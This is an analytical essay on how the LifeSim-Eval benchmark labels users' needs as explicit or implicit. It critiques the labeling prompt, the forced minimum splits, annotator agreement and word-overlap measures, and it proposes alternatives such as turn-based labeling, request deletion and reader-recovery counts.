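- the list of sub-intentions, without labels

The prompt defines an explicit intent as a "directly stated, goal-oriented purpose", usually to get information, solutions, plans or actions. An implicit intent is an "emotional, motivational, or value-based need" that the user doesn't request but implies "through tone or context".

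Before it labels anything, the model has to write three to six sentences about how the explicit and implicit items are connected. The prompt suggests four possible connections: an emotion may cause a request, an implicit need may be a higher-level value behind several requests, one kind of intent may turn into the other over time, or both may serve the same goal. The model then returns each item with its label. If the list has four or more items, at least two must be explicit and at least two implicit. Shorter lists need at least one of each. The prompt also includes worked examples, which the paper doesn't print.

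### No message to label

For the runner with the twisted ankle, the model is given a Sunday afternoon in a park, a patch of gravel, mild pain and three sub-intentions. It has to predict what the runner would say. One runner might write, "What can I do for a sore ankle?" Another might write, "I twisted my ankle on gravel. How do I treat it, and how do I stop this from happening again?" Only the second message mentions prevention. Both messages are natural, but the item can have only one label. The prompt's definition of implicit also includes tone, which the model can't use because a list of sub-intentions has no tone.

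*Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to the message helps in a similar task. Three experts sorted 1,315 real messages to chatbots into six conversational moves, such as starting a new task, amending the current one or correcting the assistant. A model given each message matched the experts' labels 87.9% of the time (kappa 0.82). A model given only a user profile and the preceding conversation matched them 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.60).

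These moves aren't the same as explicit and implicit labels, so the size of the difference may not carry over. Wang and colleagues also note that a wrong prediction can still be reasonable, since a user could often continue in several ways. The runner, too, could reasonably send either message, so even a skilled labeler couldn't predict which one.

LifeSim's wishes started out as real messages, but the labeling model isn't given the original query, which would show what a real person had asked for. It isn't given the user's overall intent either, although the model that drafts the sub-intentions is. Adding the overall intent would be easy and would probably settle the labels of many practical items, such as those for the man who slips at the zoo.

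The labels could be read as instructions rather than predictions. The simulated user gets both lists and is told to state the explicit intents directly, so if the model labels technique as explicit, the runner will ask about technique. Every assistant then faces a user with the same instructions.

This mostly answers the objection, provided that the simulated user asks for every explicit item and doesn't mention the implicit ones. Duan and colleagues ran a less specific test of whether the user's messages faithfully express the overall intent. Qwen3-32B, which plays the user in the main experiments, scored 96.7% with a judge model and 97.4% with human raters. But a simulated user that revealed every implicit need in its first message could score just as well.

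### Practical and emotional needs

The rule in the paper's appendix is about how a user expresses a need, but the prompt's definition of implicit is also about what kind of need it is. These are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | "What can I do for the pain?" | a painkiller that is safe for someone with a stomach ulcer |
| Emotional | "I'm panicking about my speech. Can you help me calm down?" | reassurance for a man who is worried about his diet |

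The prompt defines explicit intents as stated and practical, and implicit intents as unstated and emotional (or based on motives or values). The safe painkiller and the help with panic fit neither definition.

Both of these combinations occur in published benchmarks. In *Implicit Intelligence*, a user who turns on Do Not Disturb at a medical appointment has a practical, unstated need for calls from emergency contacts to get through. One of LifeSim's own simulated users, who lies in bed worrying about a speech, states an emotional need when he asks for a short, science-backed routine to help him stay calm.

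LifeSim-Eval's labels don't consistently follow the prompt's definition either. The runner's wish to prevent future injuries is practical but labelled implicit. The overwhelmed shopper's wish for a quick technique to relieve stress is at least partly emotional but labelled explicit. Perhaps the model or the annotators followed the appendix's rule and labelled items by what the user would say. The runner's label may instead result from the prompt's requirement of at least one implicit item. All three of the runner's items are practical, so the model had to label a practical one implicit.

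The definition may also have little effect. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had language models sort political texts into categories, then swapped the definitions so that each category name had another category's definition. A model that followed the new definitions would have changed its labels. On news reports about US protests, with categories such as "rally" and "march", Mistral-7B chose the label that matched the new definition only 10.8% of the time and the original label 55.8% of the time.

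"Explicit" and "implicit" are familiar words too, so a model may rely on what they usually mean, whatever the prompt's definition. This would make the flawed definition less harmful, but it would also mean that a better definition might not help much. In the same study, changing the labels on example texts did redirect the models' answers, so the unprinted examples in LifeSim-Eval's prompt could matter more than its definitions. (Mistral-7B is small and old, and a newer model may follow definitions more closely.)

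In everyday conversations, the two ways of sorting needs will often give the same result, because people ask for practical help all the time and rarely write "please reassure me". But the exceptions include some of the most important needs. A labeler who looks for emotions has no reason to mark the runner's need for a safe painkiller as implicit, even though missing the ulcer could put the runner in the hospital. If the implicit items are mostly emotional, an assistant could also score well by adding a kind sentence to every reply, without noticing anything about the particular user.

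### A minimum for each label

A checklist in LifeSim-Eval has at most five items, so the required minimum leaves very few ways to divide them:

| Items on the list | Allowed splits (explicit + implicit) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 3 | 2 + 1 or 1 + 2 |
| 4 | 2 + 2 |
| 5 | 3 + 2 or 2 + 3 |

With four items, the split is always even, so the model must mislabel at least one item if the user would directly ask for three of them, and two if the user would ask for all four. The three benchmark cases that Duan and colleagues print (the runner, the shopper and the man worried about fast food) split 2 + 1, 3 + 2 and 3 + 2.

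The minimum also makes the labels depend on each other. An item can end up implicit just because the other items on the list seem more explicit. If an annotator corrects one label on a list of four, the list no longer meets the minimum. The paper doesn't explain whether annotators can make such a correction.

Because the simulated user follows the labels, a forced label changes the conversation as well as the score. Suppose the runner's list had a fourth item, when it is safe to jog again, which most runners would ask about. If the model has to label a second item implicit and picks this one, the simulated runner won't ask about it directly, and an assistant that doesn't bring it up will lose points for failing to anticipate the question.

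The stated purpose of the minimum is "sufficient type diversity". It makes every scenario count towards both scores, so researchers can compare explicit and implicit scores on the same scenarios. They could also do this by labeling the items freely and then dropping any scenario where all the items had the same label. They would lose some scenarios, but they wouldn't label any item just to fill a quota.

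The minimum also makes it impossible to use LifeSim-Eval to estimate how often people leave their needs unstated. Before annotators make any corrections, between a third and two thirds of the items on each list are implicit because the prompt requires it.

### Recoverable by whom, and from what?

A pharmacist who reads that the runner has a stomach ulcer will immediately think of the risk of ibuprofen, but many other people won't. Whether the need for a safe painkiller is recoverable therefore depends on the reader, and the rule in the appendix doesn't specify which reader to assume.

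It also depends on what the reader can see. In LifeSim-Eval, the labeling model, the simulated user and the assistant all see different things:

| | Profile | Scene | Event | Sub-intentions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling model | yes | yes | yes | yes, without labels | no |
| Simulated user | yes | yes | yes | yes, with labels | yes |
| Assistant | a predicted version | yes | no | no | yes |

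The biggest difference is that the labeling model knows about the event and the assistant doesn't. If the labeling model knows that a man has just watched a clip about the dangers of daily fast food and has become anxious, it can easily infer that he wants reassurance. The simulated user is instructed not to mention specific life events directly, so if the man only asks how unhealthy a daily hamburger is, the assistant may have no sign of his anxiety. His need for reassurance still counts as implicit, because someone who had the context could infer it.

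People who already know what a user wants may also overestimate how much the user's words convey. Petrasch and Jucks (2026) tested this in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* with 327 German-speaking students and six stories about chatbots. In one story, a student called Hannah asks a chatbot how long the cafeteria will be open, and it tells her she has another 30 minutes. In one version she gets there in time, and in the other she finds the doors locked. Both versions end with Hannah telling the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria," in the same neutral voice.

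The chatbot gets no information about what happened at the cafeteria. Even so, when participants read or heard about a bad outcome like the locked doors, they expected the chatbot to recognize the remark as sarcastic in 35.8% of cases, compared with 1.4% after a good outcome.

Similarly, an annotator who has read the runner's sub-intention to prevent future injuries may feel that any message about the ankle obviously conveys it, and may change the label from implicit to explicit. The effect could be smaller for ordinary requests than for sarcasm, and even with sarcasm most answers weren't a clear yes. Earlier evidence is also mixed. Petrasch and Jucks describe a study in which people who knew the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence, but only overheard it, didn't overestimate what listeners would understand.

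Even with a fixed reader and context, somebody has to choose a cut-off between explicit and implicit intentions. *ImpScore* (2024) presents an automatic measure of how implicit a sentence is, treating implicitness as a matter of degree. Suppose a reader sees "I twisted my ankle on some gravel. What should I do?" and is 95% sure that the runner wants pain relief, 60% sure about advice on technique and 40% sure about prevention. The wish for advice on technique is recoverable, and therefore explicit, if the cut-off is 50% but implicit if it is 80%, and neither cut-off is obviously better.

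Many items aren't close to any reasonable cut-off. Hardly anyone would dispute that the runner would ask about the pain, or that the shopper wouldn't ask for help feeling at ease about the rain. Every labeling scheme has some borderline cases, and they don't make it useless. But specifying the reader and the context would take almost no effort and would remove some of the disagreement.

### Nearly the same need under both labels

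These pairs come from the lists for the runner and the shopper:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | how to change running technique to be safer on uneven ground | how to prevent similar ankle injuries in the future |
| Shopper | a quick technique to relieve stress and indecision | regaining emotional calm despite overwhelming choices |

The instructions for drafting sub-intentions forbid repeating the same meaning in different words, but the shopper's explicit item and one of the two implicit items come very close to doing so. If the assistant suggests a breathing exercise, a judge model could easily mark both as met, and the assistant would score 50% on implicit needs for only answering the request. A stricter judge might mark the implicit one as not met because the shopper never reports feeling calm. So the implicit score would depend on how the judge interprets that item,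 rather than on whether the assistant identified an unstated need.

Some of the overlap probably comes from the prompt, which suggests that an implicit intent can be the higher-level value behind several explicit ones. People have goals behind their requests, and it makes sense to test whether an assistant serves them.

One way to check that two items are distinct is to try writing one reply that meets only the first and another that meets only the second. This is easy for the runner. A reply about shorter steps on gravel covers technique but leaves out most of prevention, and a reply about balance training and shoes does the reverse. For the shopper, a decent reply that provides a technique for relieving stress but does nothing for calm is hard to think of. Those two items should be merged, or the second should name something that the first doesn't cover.

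### What human verification can fix

Human annotators check every label, so the model's mistakes needn't end up in the benchmark. If the model labelled a need explicit only because it was practical, annotators can correct the label, provided they use the appendix's rule instead of the prompt's definition. They can also undo a label that the model assigned only to reach the minimum, if they are allowed to.

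But the annotators can't compare the labels with the user's words either, because the simulated user needs the labeled lists before the conversation starts. Like the model, they have to guess what the user will say. The experiments on anchoring suggest that they may also tend to accept the label they see. The printed cases with overlapping needs come from the finished benchmark, so checking the labels didn't remove the overlap.

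Even so, an approximate split can be useful. LifeSim-Eval's labels roughly separate what a user would ask for first from everything else that would help, and an assistant that answers only the literal question should do worse on the second group. Random labelling mistakes would mix the two groups and usually make the difference between their scores look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain why every assistant did worse on implicit needs.

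Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern are more worrying than random ones. If the labels partly sort needs into practical and emotional ones, some of the difference in scores may arise because emotional needs are harder to satisfy, or because it is harder to get a judge model to score them as satisfied, and not because the user left them unstated.

### Needs that the user states later

A label can be right when the conversation starts and wrong a few messages later. This happens to the man at the gym, whose implicit intention is to find a low-impact workout without running. Duan and colleagues print four of his messages:

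| Message | What the man asks | What the assistant recommends | Has he stated the need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | how to burn fat more efficiently | strength training, intervals, less processed food, more protein | no |
| 2 | which strength training works best | squats, deadlifts, push-ups and rows | no |
| 3 | how to start with intervals | 20 seconds of effort and 40 seconds of rest, by brisk walking or cycling | no |
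| 4 | an option without running or high impact | adjusting the intensity and choosing comfortable exercises | yes |

The assistant's last reply is bad because it ignores what the man has just said he wants, not because it fails to infer an unstated need. Duan and colleagues list the item as implicit, yet they describe the failure as a mismatch with his "stated preference".

The first three replies aren't a fair test of inference either. The printed profile describes the man as patient, confident and fond of structured, evidence-based advice. It doesn't mention sore knees, a dislike of running or anything else that points to low-impact exercise, and neither do the scene or the event. Before the fourth message, the assistant could have discovered the preference only by asking what kind of exercise he likes. The need was therefore never something that an assistant could work out by reasoning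 about the context, which is what the rule requires of an implicit item. (The assistant also happened to suggest cycling in its third reply, which is low-impact and isn't running, so a generous judge might mark the item as met.)

The man's complaint is what one would expect from a simulated user told to show gentle dissatisfaction when the assistant misses an implicit need, since it is hard to complain about an unmet need without revealing it. A separate prompt, used to decide whether the user continues the conversation, also encourages the user to express the full intent before leaving.

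This gives more help to assistants that do badly. An assistant that keeps recommending intervals gets a complaint that reveals what to do, and can then end up with the same credit as one that suggested swimming straight away without a hint.

Explicit items have the opposite problem. The simulated user should reveal its requests gradually, so most of them are unstated at first. The new mother asks when to change her baby's diaper, then how to keep the baby calm, and only in her third message how to prevent diaper rash. An assistant that mentioned rash cream in its first reply would have anticipated her question, but it would get no implicit credit because preventing rash is presumably an explicit item.

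Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When Users Change Their Minds* that a simulated user's wording can hide a weakness in an assistant. They had an AI agent carry out 100 tasks, such as deliveries and shop orders, for a simulated user who revised the request along the way. The agent's average score for partly completed tasks was 0.103 lower than when it got the final request directly. When the simulated user restated the final request at the end, this difference no longer showed up. This test used only one agent, and the share of fully completed tasks didn't change. Changing a request also differs from leaving a need unstated, but in both cases the user's wording can reveal what the assistant is supposed to work out.

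Other benchmarks control more strictly what the simulated user reveals. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), the simulator doesn't know the user's underlying preferences, so it can't leak them. It makes requests from a fixed to-do list and gives minimal feedback. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulator knows the hidden needs but reveals each one only when the assistant asks a matching question. Asking again earns no more credit. Researchers can therefore see exactly when each need became known and whether the assistant found it by asking.

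These users are less realistic. Most people who got generic advice three times would complain, as the man at the gym does, and a good assistant should be able to infer what they need from the complaint. LifeSim-Eval can reasonably include complaints, but it should record when they happen. Otherwise, it can't distinguish an assistant that anticipates a need from one that responds to a complaint.

### A tighter rule

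To decide whether a need is recoverable, annotators need to know four things:

- *The utterance.* They use the messages the user actually sent, not a guess about what the user would say.
- *The reader.* This could be an adult with ordinary general knowledge but no special training, such as in medicine.
- *The context.* The reader can see anything the messages refer to, such as a photo of the ankle, and the assistant's replies. The reader can't see the profile, the event or the list of sub-intentions.
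- *The turn.* The label applies at a particular point in the conversation, just before the assistant's next reply.

An item would then be explicit at a given turn if the annotator can point to words in the user's messages so far that ask for it or state it as a condition, and implicit otherwise. This also replaces the vague threshold with something another annotator can check, because whoever calls an item explicit has to quote the words. To keep annotators from reading the need into the messages, one person could list the requests in them before another compares that list with the sub-intentions.

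Under this rule, the man's preference for low-impact exercise is implicit for the first three messages and explicit from the fourth. An assistant that suggests swimming in its first reply gets credit for meeting an unstated need, while one that suggests it only after the complaint gets credit for following a request. The type of need no longer matters, so a request for help with panic is explicit and an unmentioned ulcer is implicit. The rule also sets no minimum for either label.

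Implicit items need a second check, this time with everything the assistant can see, including the predicted profile and the scene. If none of it points to the need, the benchmark shouldn't penalize the assistant for failing to infer it. It could still give the assistant credit for asking a question that would uncover the need, as *π-BENCH* does.

*Enjoy Your Talk* labels each message separately, so its labels can change as the conversation develops, but they don't track which checklist items the user has stated.

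The main drawback of labeling by turn is the amount of work. LifeSim-Eval labels scenarios, so the same 1,200 lists can be used for every assistant. Labeling by turn would require separate labels for each assistant's conversations, because different assistants lead the user to say different things. For the 14 assistants in the main comparison, that would mean labeling 16,800 conversations. A language model would have to do most of the labeling, with people checking a sample.

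An option that takes less work is to write one opening message per scenario that contains all the explicit requests, and to send it to every assistant. Annotators would label the items once, against that message, and the simulated user would reveal nothing else unless asked. The conversations would be less lifelike, since few people put everything they want into one message, but the labels would describe what the user actually sent.

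## How far annotators agree, and labelling methods that need less judgement

Annotators may disagree about what a user's message conveys even when they can read the actual message. The most direct evidence comes from a test of EvalAgent, the system that collects grading criteria from web advice. Wadhwa and colleagues asked three people whether each criterion was obvious from the instruction. The three agreed almost perfectly on criteria that restated the instruction, but on the rest they agreed little more than expected by chance.

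### What three annotators found obvious

The annotators were two Upwork freelancers and one person with a linguistics degree. After a qualification round, they judged 700 criteria for 54 instructions (the counts for the separate methods add up to 751). They were told to call a criterion obvious if the instruction stated it or if it was common sense. For example, correct grammar counted as obvious, but bold text for highlights didn't.

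| Source of the criteria | Rated obvious | Fleiss' kappa | Two annotators agree (estimate) | All three agree (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the instruction | 96% | 0.88 | 99% | 99% |
| A model prompted for 30 criteria | 78% | 0.23 | 74% | 60% |
| EvalAgent's web search | 58% | 0.25 | 63% | 45% |
| People | 73% | 0.26 | 71% | 56% |

Wadhwa and colleagues report only the first two columns of numbers, but one can estimate raw agreement from them. For the web criteria, two annotators who answered at random in the same proportions would agree on 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%, of the criteria. A kappa of 0.25 puts the real annotators' agreement a quarter of the way from 51% to 100%, at 63%.

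Lopsided classes aren't the main reason for low kappa here, although they can produce it. Kappa was only 0.25 for the web criteria, which were divided fairly evenly between obvious and not obvious. The criteria split from the instruction were by far the most lopsided, but their kappa was 0.88. The annotators seem to have disagreed about only two or so of those 144 criteria, which is why kappa was high.

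Sensible annotators can disagree about what a request implies. One user wanted a caption for a video of a fun dance. All three annotators found it obvious that the caption shouldn't be convoluted, but only two found it obvious that it should be funny or light-hearted, and only one that it should include emojis.

Wadhwa and colleagues expected low agreement on unstated criteria, since an expert may find something obvious that a novice has never heard of. This is plausible, but it means that a benchmark's labels depend on whom its makers hire. The annotators also rated how relevant each criterion was, from 1 to 3. Kappa for these ratings was 0.64 for the criteria split from the instruction and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the rest. People therefore disagree about which unstated needs matter as well as which are obvious. This is a reason to worry about LifeSim-Eval, where experts choose which items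 to keep.

### Why "obvious" isn't the same as "explicit"

A user who asks for a cover letter doesn't ask for correct grammar, but the letter should obviously have it. Benchmarks differ on whether such an obvious but unstated criterion counts as explicit. EvalAgent's definition treats extremely obvious criteria as explicit, so asking its annotators whether a criterion is obvious is close to asking whether it is explicit. Most other benchmarks don't define explicit needs this way.

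If the question had been "Did the user ask for this?", annotators could have answered no for both the grammar and the bold text without agreeing on what counts as common sense. Agreement would probably have been higher than 0.25.

Recoverability, meaning whether a reader could work out the need from the user's words, is much closer to what the three annotators had to judge. It requires deciding how much an ordinary reader would infer, and people differ on that. The low kappas are therefore a warning mostly for benchmarks that define explicit needs by recoverability, as LifeSim-Eval does, and less so for a rule that makes annotators point to the words in which the user asks for something.

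EvalAgent differs from LifeSim-Eval in two other ways. Its criteria describe features of a piece of writing, and people might agree either more or less about personal needs such as reassurance. Its annotators could also see the user's instruction, whereas LifeSim-Eval's have to label items before the simulated user has written anything, which should make agreement harder.

### What AURA and LifeSim-Eval measured

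*AURA* reports a much better kappa of 0.61 for its labels of implicit needs, but its annotators weren't deciding whether a need was implicit. Two computer science graduate students sorted 25 queries into five types of hidden need:

- *availability*: "where is Lin Wei?", from someone who wants to know if Lin Wei is free
- *mood*: "how is Chen Mei today?"
- *appropriateness*: "is now a good time to invite Lin Wei for coffee?"
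- *latent goal*: "what is Lin Wei up to?"
- *second-order belief*: "does Lin Wei think Zhang Hao is free?"

The test's makers included all 25 queries because they considered the need implicit, but nobody asked the students whether they agreed. The students might have disagreed about, for example, the query asking what Lin Wei thinks about Zhang Hao. The person asking seems to want to know exactly that, and the benchmark's correct answer is to report what Lin Wei believes.

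The students chose the same type for 17 of the 25 queries, or 68%. With five types, they would match by chance on only about 18% of these queries, so 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.61. With two equally common labels, such as explicit and implicit, the same agreement would give a kappa of only 0.36. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the kappa is wide, roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A single annotator labelled the other 75 queries in the full benchmark.

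The eight disagreements are more informative than the kappa coefficient. Four were between mood and either availability or appropriateness. For example, "Does Zhang Hao look busy?" could be about his schedule or his state of mind. Three were between appropriateness and availability, as with "Can I ask Wang Jun for a favor right now?" The paper attributes all eight to these two boundaries but accounts for only seven. The students agreed on whether the latent-goal and second-order-belief types applied for 24 of the 25 queries. Merging mood and availability into one type raises kappa to 0.68.

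Most of the confusion came from a few types with overlapping definitions, and merging or redefining them helps. This could help benchmarks with several kinds of need, but it is less useful when the only labels are explicit and implicit, since merging them would leave nothing to measure.

The coefficients for LifeSim-Eval also don't cover the explicit and implicit labels. The average alpha of 0.80 is for the judge models' scores. Duan and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.85 among three master's students who rated how well the simulated user stuck to its intent, profile and situation, and how natural its messages sounded. To measure agreement on the labels, two annotators would only have had to label some of the items separately, before seeing the model's answer.

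### Counting shared words

If people can't agree on the label, a formula might do the job. Wadhwa and colleagues calculate the implicitness of a criterion from the words it shares with the user's prompt:

implicitness = 1 − (words in both the criterion and the prompt / words in the criterion)

The formula ignores common words such as "the" and "should", counts each remaining word once, and adds a tiny number to the denominator so that it is never zero.

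One user in their data wants "to give a short podcast on why sleep is important" for an audience that gets little of it. A human-written criterion requires empathy with "individuals who rarely get sleep". Ten of its words count: response, empathy, acknowledging, understanding, feelings, struggles, individuals, rarely, get and sleep. The last three also appear in the prompt, so implicitness is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The score would be 0.6 if "individuals" matched the singular "individual" in the prompt, but it doesn't.

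This is a reasonable result, since the user didn't ask for empathy. But it is easy to invent criteria for the same prompt that the formula gets wrong:

| The response should... | Shared words | Implicitness | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the episode brief | 0 of 4 | 1.0 | yes, by asking for a "short podcast" |
| get the audience to give up coffee | 3 of 5 | 0.4 | no |

The first criterion paraphrases the request and gets the highest possible score for implicitness. The second is about a drink the user never mentioned, but it shares the words "get", "audience" and "give" with the prompt.

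Something similar seems to have happened in the published data. A criterion about discussing "the importance of sleep" in depth has a score of 1.0, even though the prompt asks why sleep is important and contains "sleep" twice. "Importance" doesn't match "important", and the comma after "sleep" may have kept that word from matching too.

The averages have the same problem. Criteria that a model split directly from the instruction should average close to zero, but they average 0.50. Part of the excess comes from the standard opening, "The response should...", because "response" counts as a word and few prompts contain it. On Dolomites, a set of expert writing tasks, the criteria split from the instruction average 0.65. On WritingBench, a freely prompted model's criteria average only 0.51, even though that model could go beyond the instruction. A cut-off of 0.6 would therefore label the typical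 stated criterion on Dolomites as implicit and the typical freely generated one on WritingBench as explicit.

Wadhwa and colleagues use the measure to compare thousands of criteria from different methods. It may be accurate enough for that, because many of the errors average out, but not for labelling a single checklist item. A measure that compares meanings instead of words would catch "brief episode", but somebody would still have to justify its cut-off.

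### Deleting part of a complete request

Researchers can also start with a request that states everything and remove part of it. Nobody then has to judge whether the user stated that part, because the researchers know they removed it.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) splits complete instructions from existing benchmarks, such as the math word problems in GSM8K, into pieces called shards. The first shard always gives the main question, such as how long something will take, and each later shard adds one element of the original, such as a condition. This is meant to simulate a user who reveals the details over several turns, but a researcher could also send only the first shard and treat the rest as unstated.

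The method also works for the runner with the twisted ankle. One of the runner's possible messages was, "I twisted my ankle on gravel. How do I treat it, and how do I stop this from happening again?" Deleting the second question makes prevention an unstated need, and there is good evidence that the need is real because the original message included it.

This takes little human work, because a language model can do the splitting and a person only has to check that the remaining text doesn't give the missing part away. For LifeSim-Eval, an obvious source would be the real chatbot messages from which Duan and colleagues extracted their users' wishes.

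The main weakness of deletion is that it only works on what people write. The constraints stated in the Ask-then-Critique prompts covered just 29% of the students' criteria, and deletion can't turn the other 71% into test items. For example, a runner who has forgotten about a stomach ulcer won't mention it, so nobody can delete it. The needs people leave out may also differ from the ones a researcher removes. People tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention or what they haven't thought of, whereas the writer thought a deleted condition was worth mentioning.

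Deletion also settles only whether a need is stated, not whether anyone could infer it. If the missing shard says that a worker takes a 20-minute break, an assistant can't work out the 20 minutes by reasoning. It should ask for the number or state an assumption, and a benchmark shouldn't count its inability to guess the number as a failure of inference.

### Rewriting vague questions

The opposite method is to add what a real user left out. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) does this for 653 questions that people posted with a photo on Korean websites. One person who had taken down a hook asked, "How do I remove this?" The rewritten question is how to remove "the metal fitting left after detaching the white ceiling hook hanger".

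GPT-5.1 wrote the new versions. It had to keep the original intent without broadening or narrowing it, name the subject, replace words like "this" and "here", and describe what the image shows. It could search the web only to check names. Three annotators then compared all 653 rewrites with the images, corrected invented details and removed anything too specific. Anything a rewrite adds to the original is something the user left unsaid.

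Choi and colleagues tested six models on both the original questions and the rewrites. Scores were 8 to 22 points higher on the rewrites, with GPT-5 rising from 48.0% to 57.6% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search helped GPT-5 less, raising its score on the original questions to about 55.6%.

These gains show that wording matters, but they don't measure how well a model infers unstated needs. Some of the improvement comes from help with the image, since a model given the words "white ceiling hook hanger" no longer has to recognize the object in the photo. Choi and colleagues had also removed questions that three older models could answer easily, so gains on ordinary questions may differ.

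A more basic limitation for labelling is that the rewrites mostly fill in what the user was referring to. In relevance theory, what a word refers to is part of the explicature, and a request for help with "this" is still an explicit request. Because the rewriter wasn't allowed to broaden the intent, a rewrite shouldn't add a separate need, such as how to fill the hole in the ceiling afterwards. Paired rewrites are good for testing whether an assistant understands a vague request, but not much use for finding needs beyond it.

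The amount of work depends on which steps are counted. Choi and colleagues started with 86,052 questions and kept 0.76% of them after filtering by models and a review by seven native Korean speakers. Most of the work was finding suitable questions. Rewriting them and checking the rewrites took much less, though people still had to look at every pair. None of the original posters confirmed that the rewrite was what they had meant.

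### Hidden goals that the designer knows

In an artificial task, the designer can decide what the user wants and then hide some of it, so annotators don't have to agree on what was left unsaid. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) does this with planning problems, in which a robot has to make certain facts true. In one example, the user wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot holding block 2, but the robot is told only the first of these goals.

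They generated 500 such problems in five standard domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and operating planetary rovers. Each problem had two to six goals, and a program randomly removed between one and five of them from the robot's version. The human also had some false beliefs about the starting situation, so expected the robot to follow a plan that wouldn't work. The models were given this plan and had to work out the human's full list of goals.

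An exact answer key makes the scoring strict. In the rover problems, Qwen3.5-27B found 75% of the hidden goals but gave the right set, with nothing missing or added, in only 56% of cases. In the satellite problems, Gemma-4-26B found 30% of the hidden goals and gave the right set in 8% of cases. The key also shows when a model has invented a goal, which most checklists can't show because they list only what the user wants.

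Making the problems takes little more than computer time, but the key records only what is hidden, not whether anyone could find it. The human's plan would achieve the true goals, but it would also make other facts true that the human may not care about. Two different lists of goals could therefore fit the same plan, and even a perfect reasoner would then have to guess.

Letting the models ask questions sometimes helped a lot with this. Gemma's share of exactly right hidden sets rose from 18% to 55% on the block problems, but Qwen's fell from 56% to 52% on the rover problems. Another language model played the human, and its poor answers limited the benefit of having an exact answer key. Sometimes it listed all the goals, which left the model asking the questions with nothing to infer. At other times it replied that there were no goals "beyond what was explicitly listed", although the model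 asking hadn't seen the list.

The other weakness is that randomly deleting facts from a list tests whether a model can reason about goals, but not whether it understands what people tend to leave unsaid. People don't forget to mention a stomach ulcer for the same reasons they might forget to mention block 2.

*π-BENCH* is more realistic. Its tasks come from the working routines of experts, and each task has a list of hidden intents. Each of its five simulated users has six groups of two or three tasks, and later tasks in a group need information from earlier ones. For example, a user may settle on a file format and naming convention in one session and expect the agent to use them in a later one. The designers know that the later request leaves out the convention, and they know where the evidence for it is.

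This costs much more, because experts have to carry out each task, review it and produce a reference solution. It doesn't remove all judgement either. A hidden intent counts as recoverable even if the agent can learn it only by asking. Almost any need can be learned by asking, so this condition is much weaker than requiring the intent to be recoverable from the user's words.

### Asking the person who wrote the message

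Only the user knows what a request was for, so researchers working with real users can ask them. After sending a message but before reading the reply, the user would list everything they hope to get from the reply. They would then mark which items they had asked for.

The closest existing data are the Ask-then-Critique prompts, for which students graded the answers to their own requests. The criteria they used had an average implicitness of 0.89 by the word-overlap formula. For InfoBench, where other people wrote the criteria by splitting up the instructions, the average was 0.54. The formula is crude, but a difference of this size suggests that requesters care about a lot that an outsider who works from the instruction wouldn't write down. (The students may have thought of some criteria only when they read the answers.)

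The list of wants is more trustworthy than the marks. Users know what they want, apart from needs they are unaware of. But they are poor judges of what their message conveys, because they already know what they meant. Petrasch and Jucks found this mistake when people who knew the background expected a chatbot to recognize sarcasm. A runner who was thinking about prevention while typing "What should I do about my ankle?" may believe the question covered it.

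It therefore makes sense for requesters to decide what belongs on the list and for other people to decide what the message says. This adds perhaps a minute or two of work per user. The bigger obstacle is finding real users willing to share their conversations.

### Counting how many readers recover a need

Recoverability depends on what readers can work out from a message, so researchers can test it by showing the message to several people who know nothing else about the user and asking each to write down what the user wants. They can then count how many people mention each need on the checklist. The readers never see the checklist, so it can't influence their answers.

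Take the message "I've twisted my ankle and I have a race on Saturday. What can I do for the pain?" Suppose 20 readers see it and list everything the runner might want from the reply. Another 20 are told only that a runner has twisted an ankle and is writing to an AI assistant. They serve as a control group, because some needs are easy to guess without any message. All the numbers in this table are invented:

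| Need | Readers who saw the message | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy for the pain | 20 of 20 (100%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Whether to race on Saturday | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| When to see a doctor | 7 of 20 (35%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| How to prevent similar injuries | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| A painkiller that is safe with an ulcer | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

The control group makes the results much easier to interpret. Many readers think of a doctor, but just as many do so without the message, so this need comes from general knowledge about ankles and not from anything the runner wrote. The race is the opposite. Hardly anyone would think of it without the message, and most people do with it. (The remedy is a reminder that the control group isn't a test of whether the user stated something. Most people can guess that someone with a twisted ankle wants pain relief,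 but the runner asked for it anyway.)

The race example also shows why the definition of "explicit" matters. The runner doesn't ask whether to race, so the need is implicit under a rule that requires the user to ask in words. But 80% of readers recover the need, so it is explicit under a rule based on how many readers recover it, unless the cut-off is above 80%. Both labels are correct, so a benchmark has to choose one or publish both.

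The readers may also mention needs that aren't on the checklist. If nine of the 20 wrote that the runner wants to know whether the ankle is broken, the checklist is probably missing an item.

Some judgement remains, because people describe the same need in different words. Someone must decide, for example, whether "how long to rest" counts as "whether to race on Saturday". Two people should match the readers' lists to the checklist separately and report how often they agree. They need clear instructions, but comparing two short phrases is easier than deciding what an imaginary reader could infer. Telling the readers to "List everything the runner might want" will produce longer lists than "List what the runner is asking for", so a published result should include the exact wording.

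Twenty readers also give only a rough estimate. If seven of them mention a doctor, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the true share could be from 14% to 56%. With 100 readers, the margin would be about 9 points.

At two minutes per message, 20 readers for each of LifeSim-Eval's 1,200 scenarios would take 800 hours. At $30 an hour, the base rate that Wadhwa and colleagues paid, that would cost $24,000, not including the control group and the matching. A random sample of 100 scenarios would cost about $2,000 and would be enough to show how well the existing labels match what readers recover. Each sampled scenario would also need an actual message.

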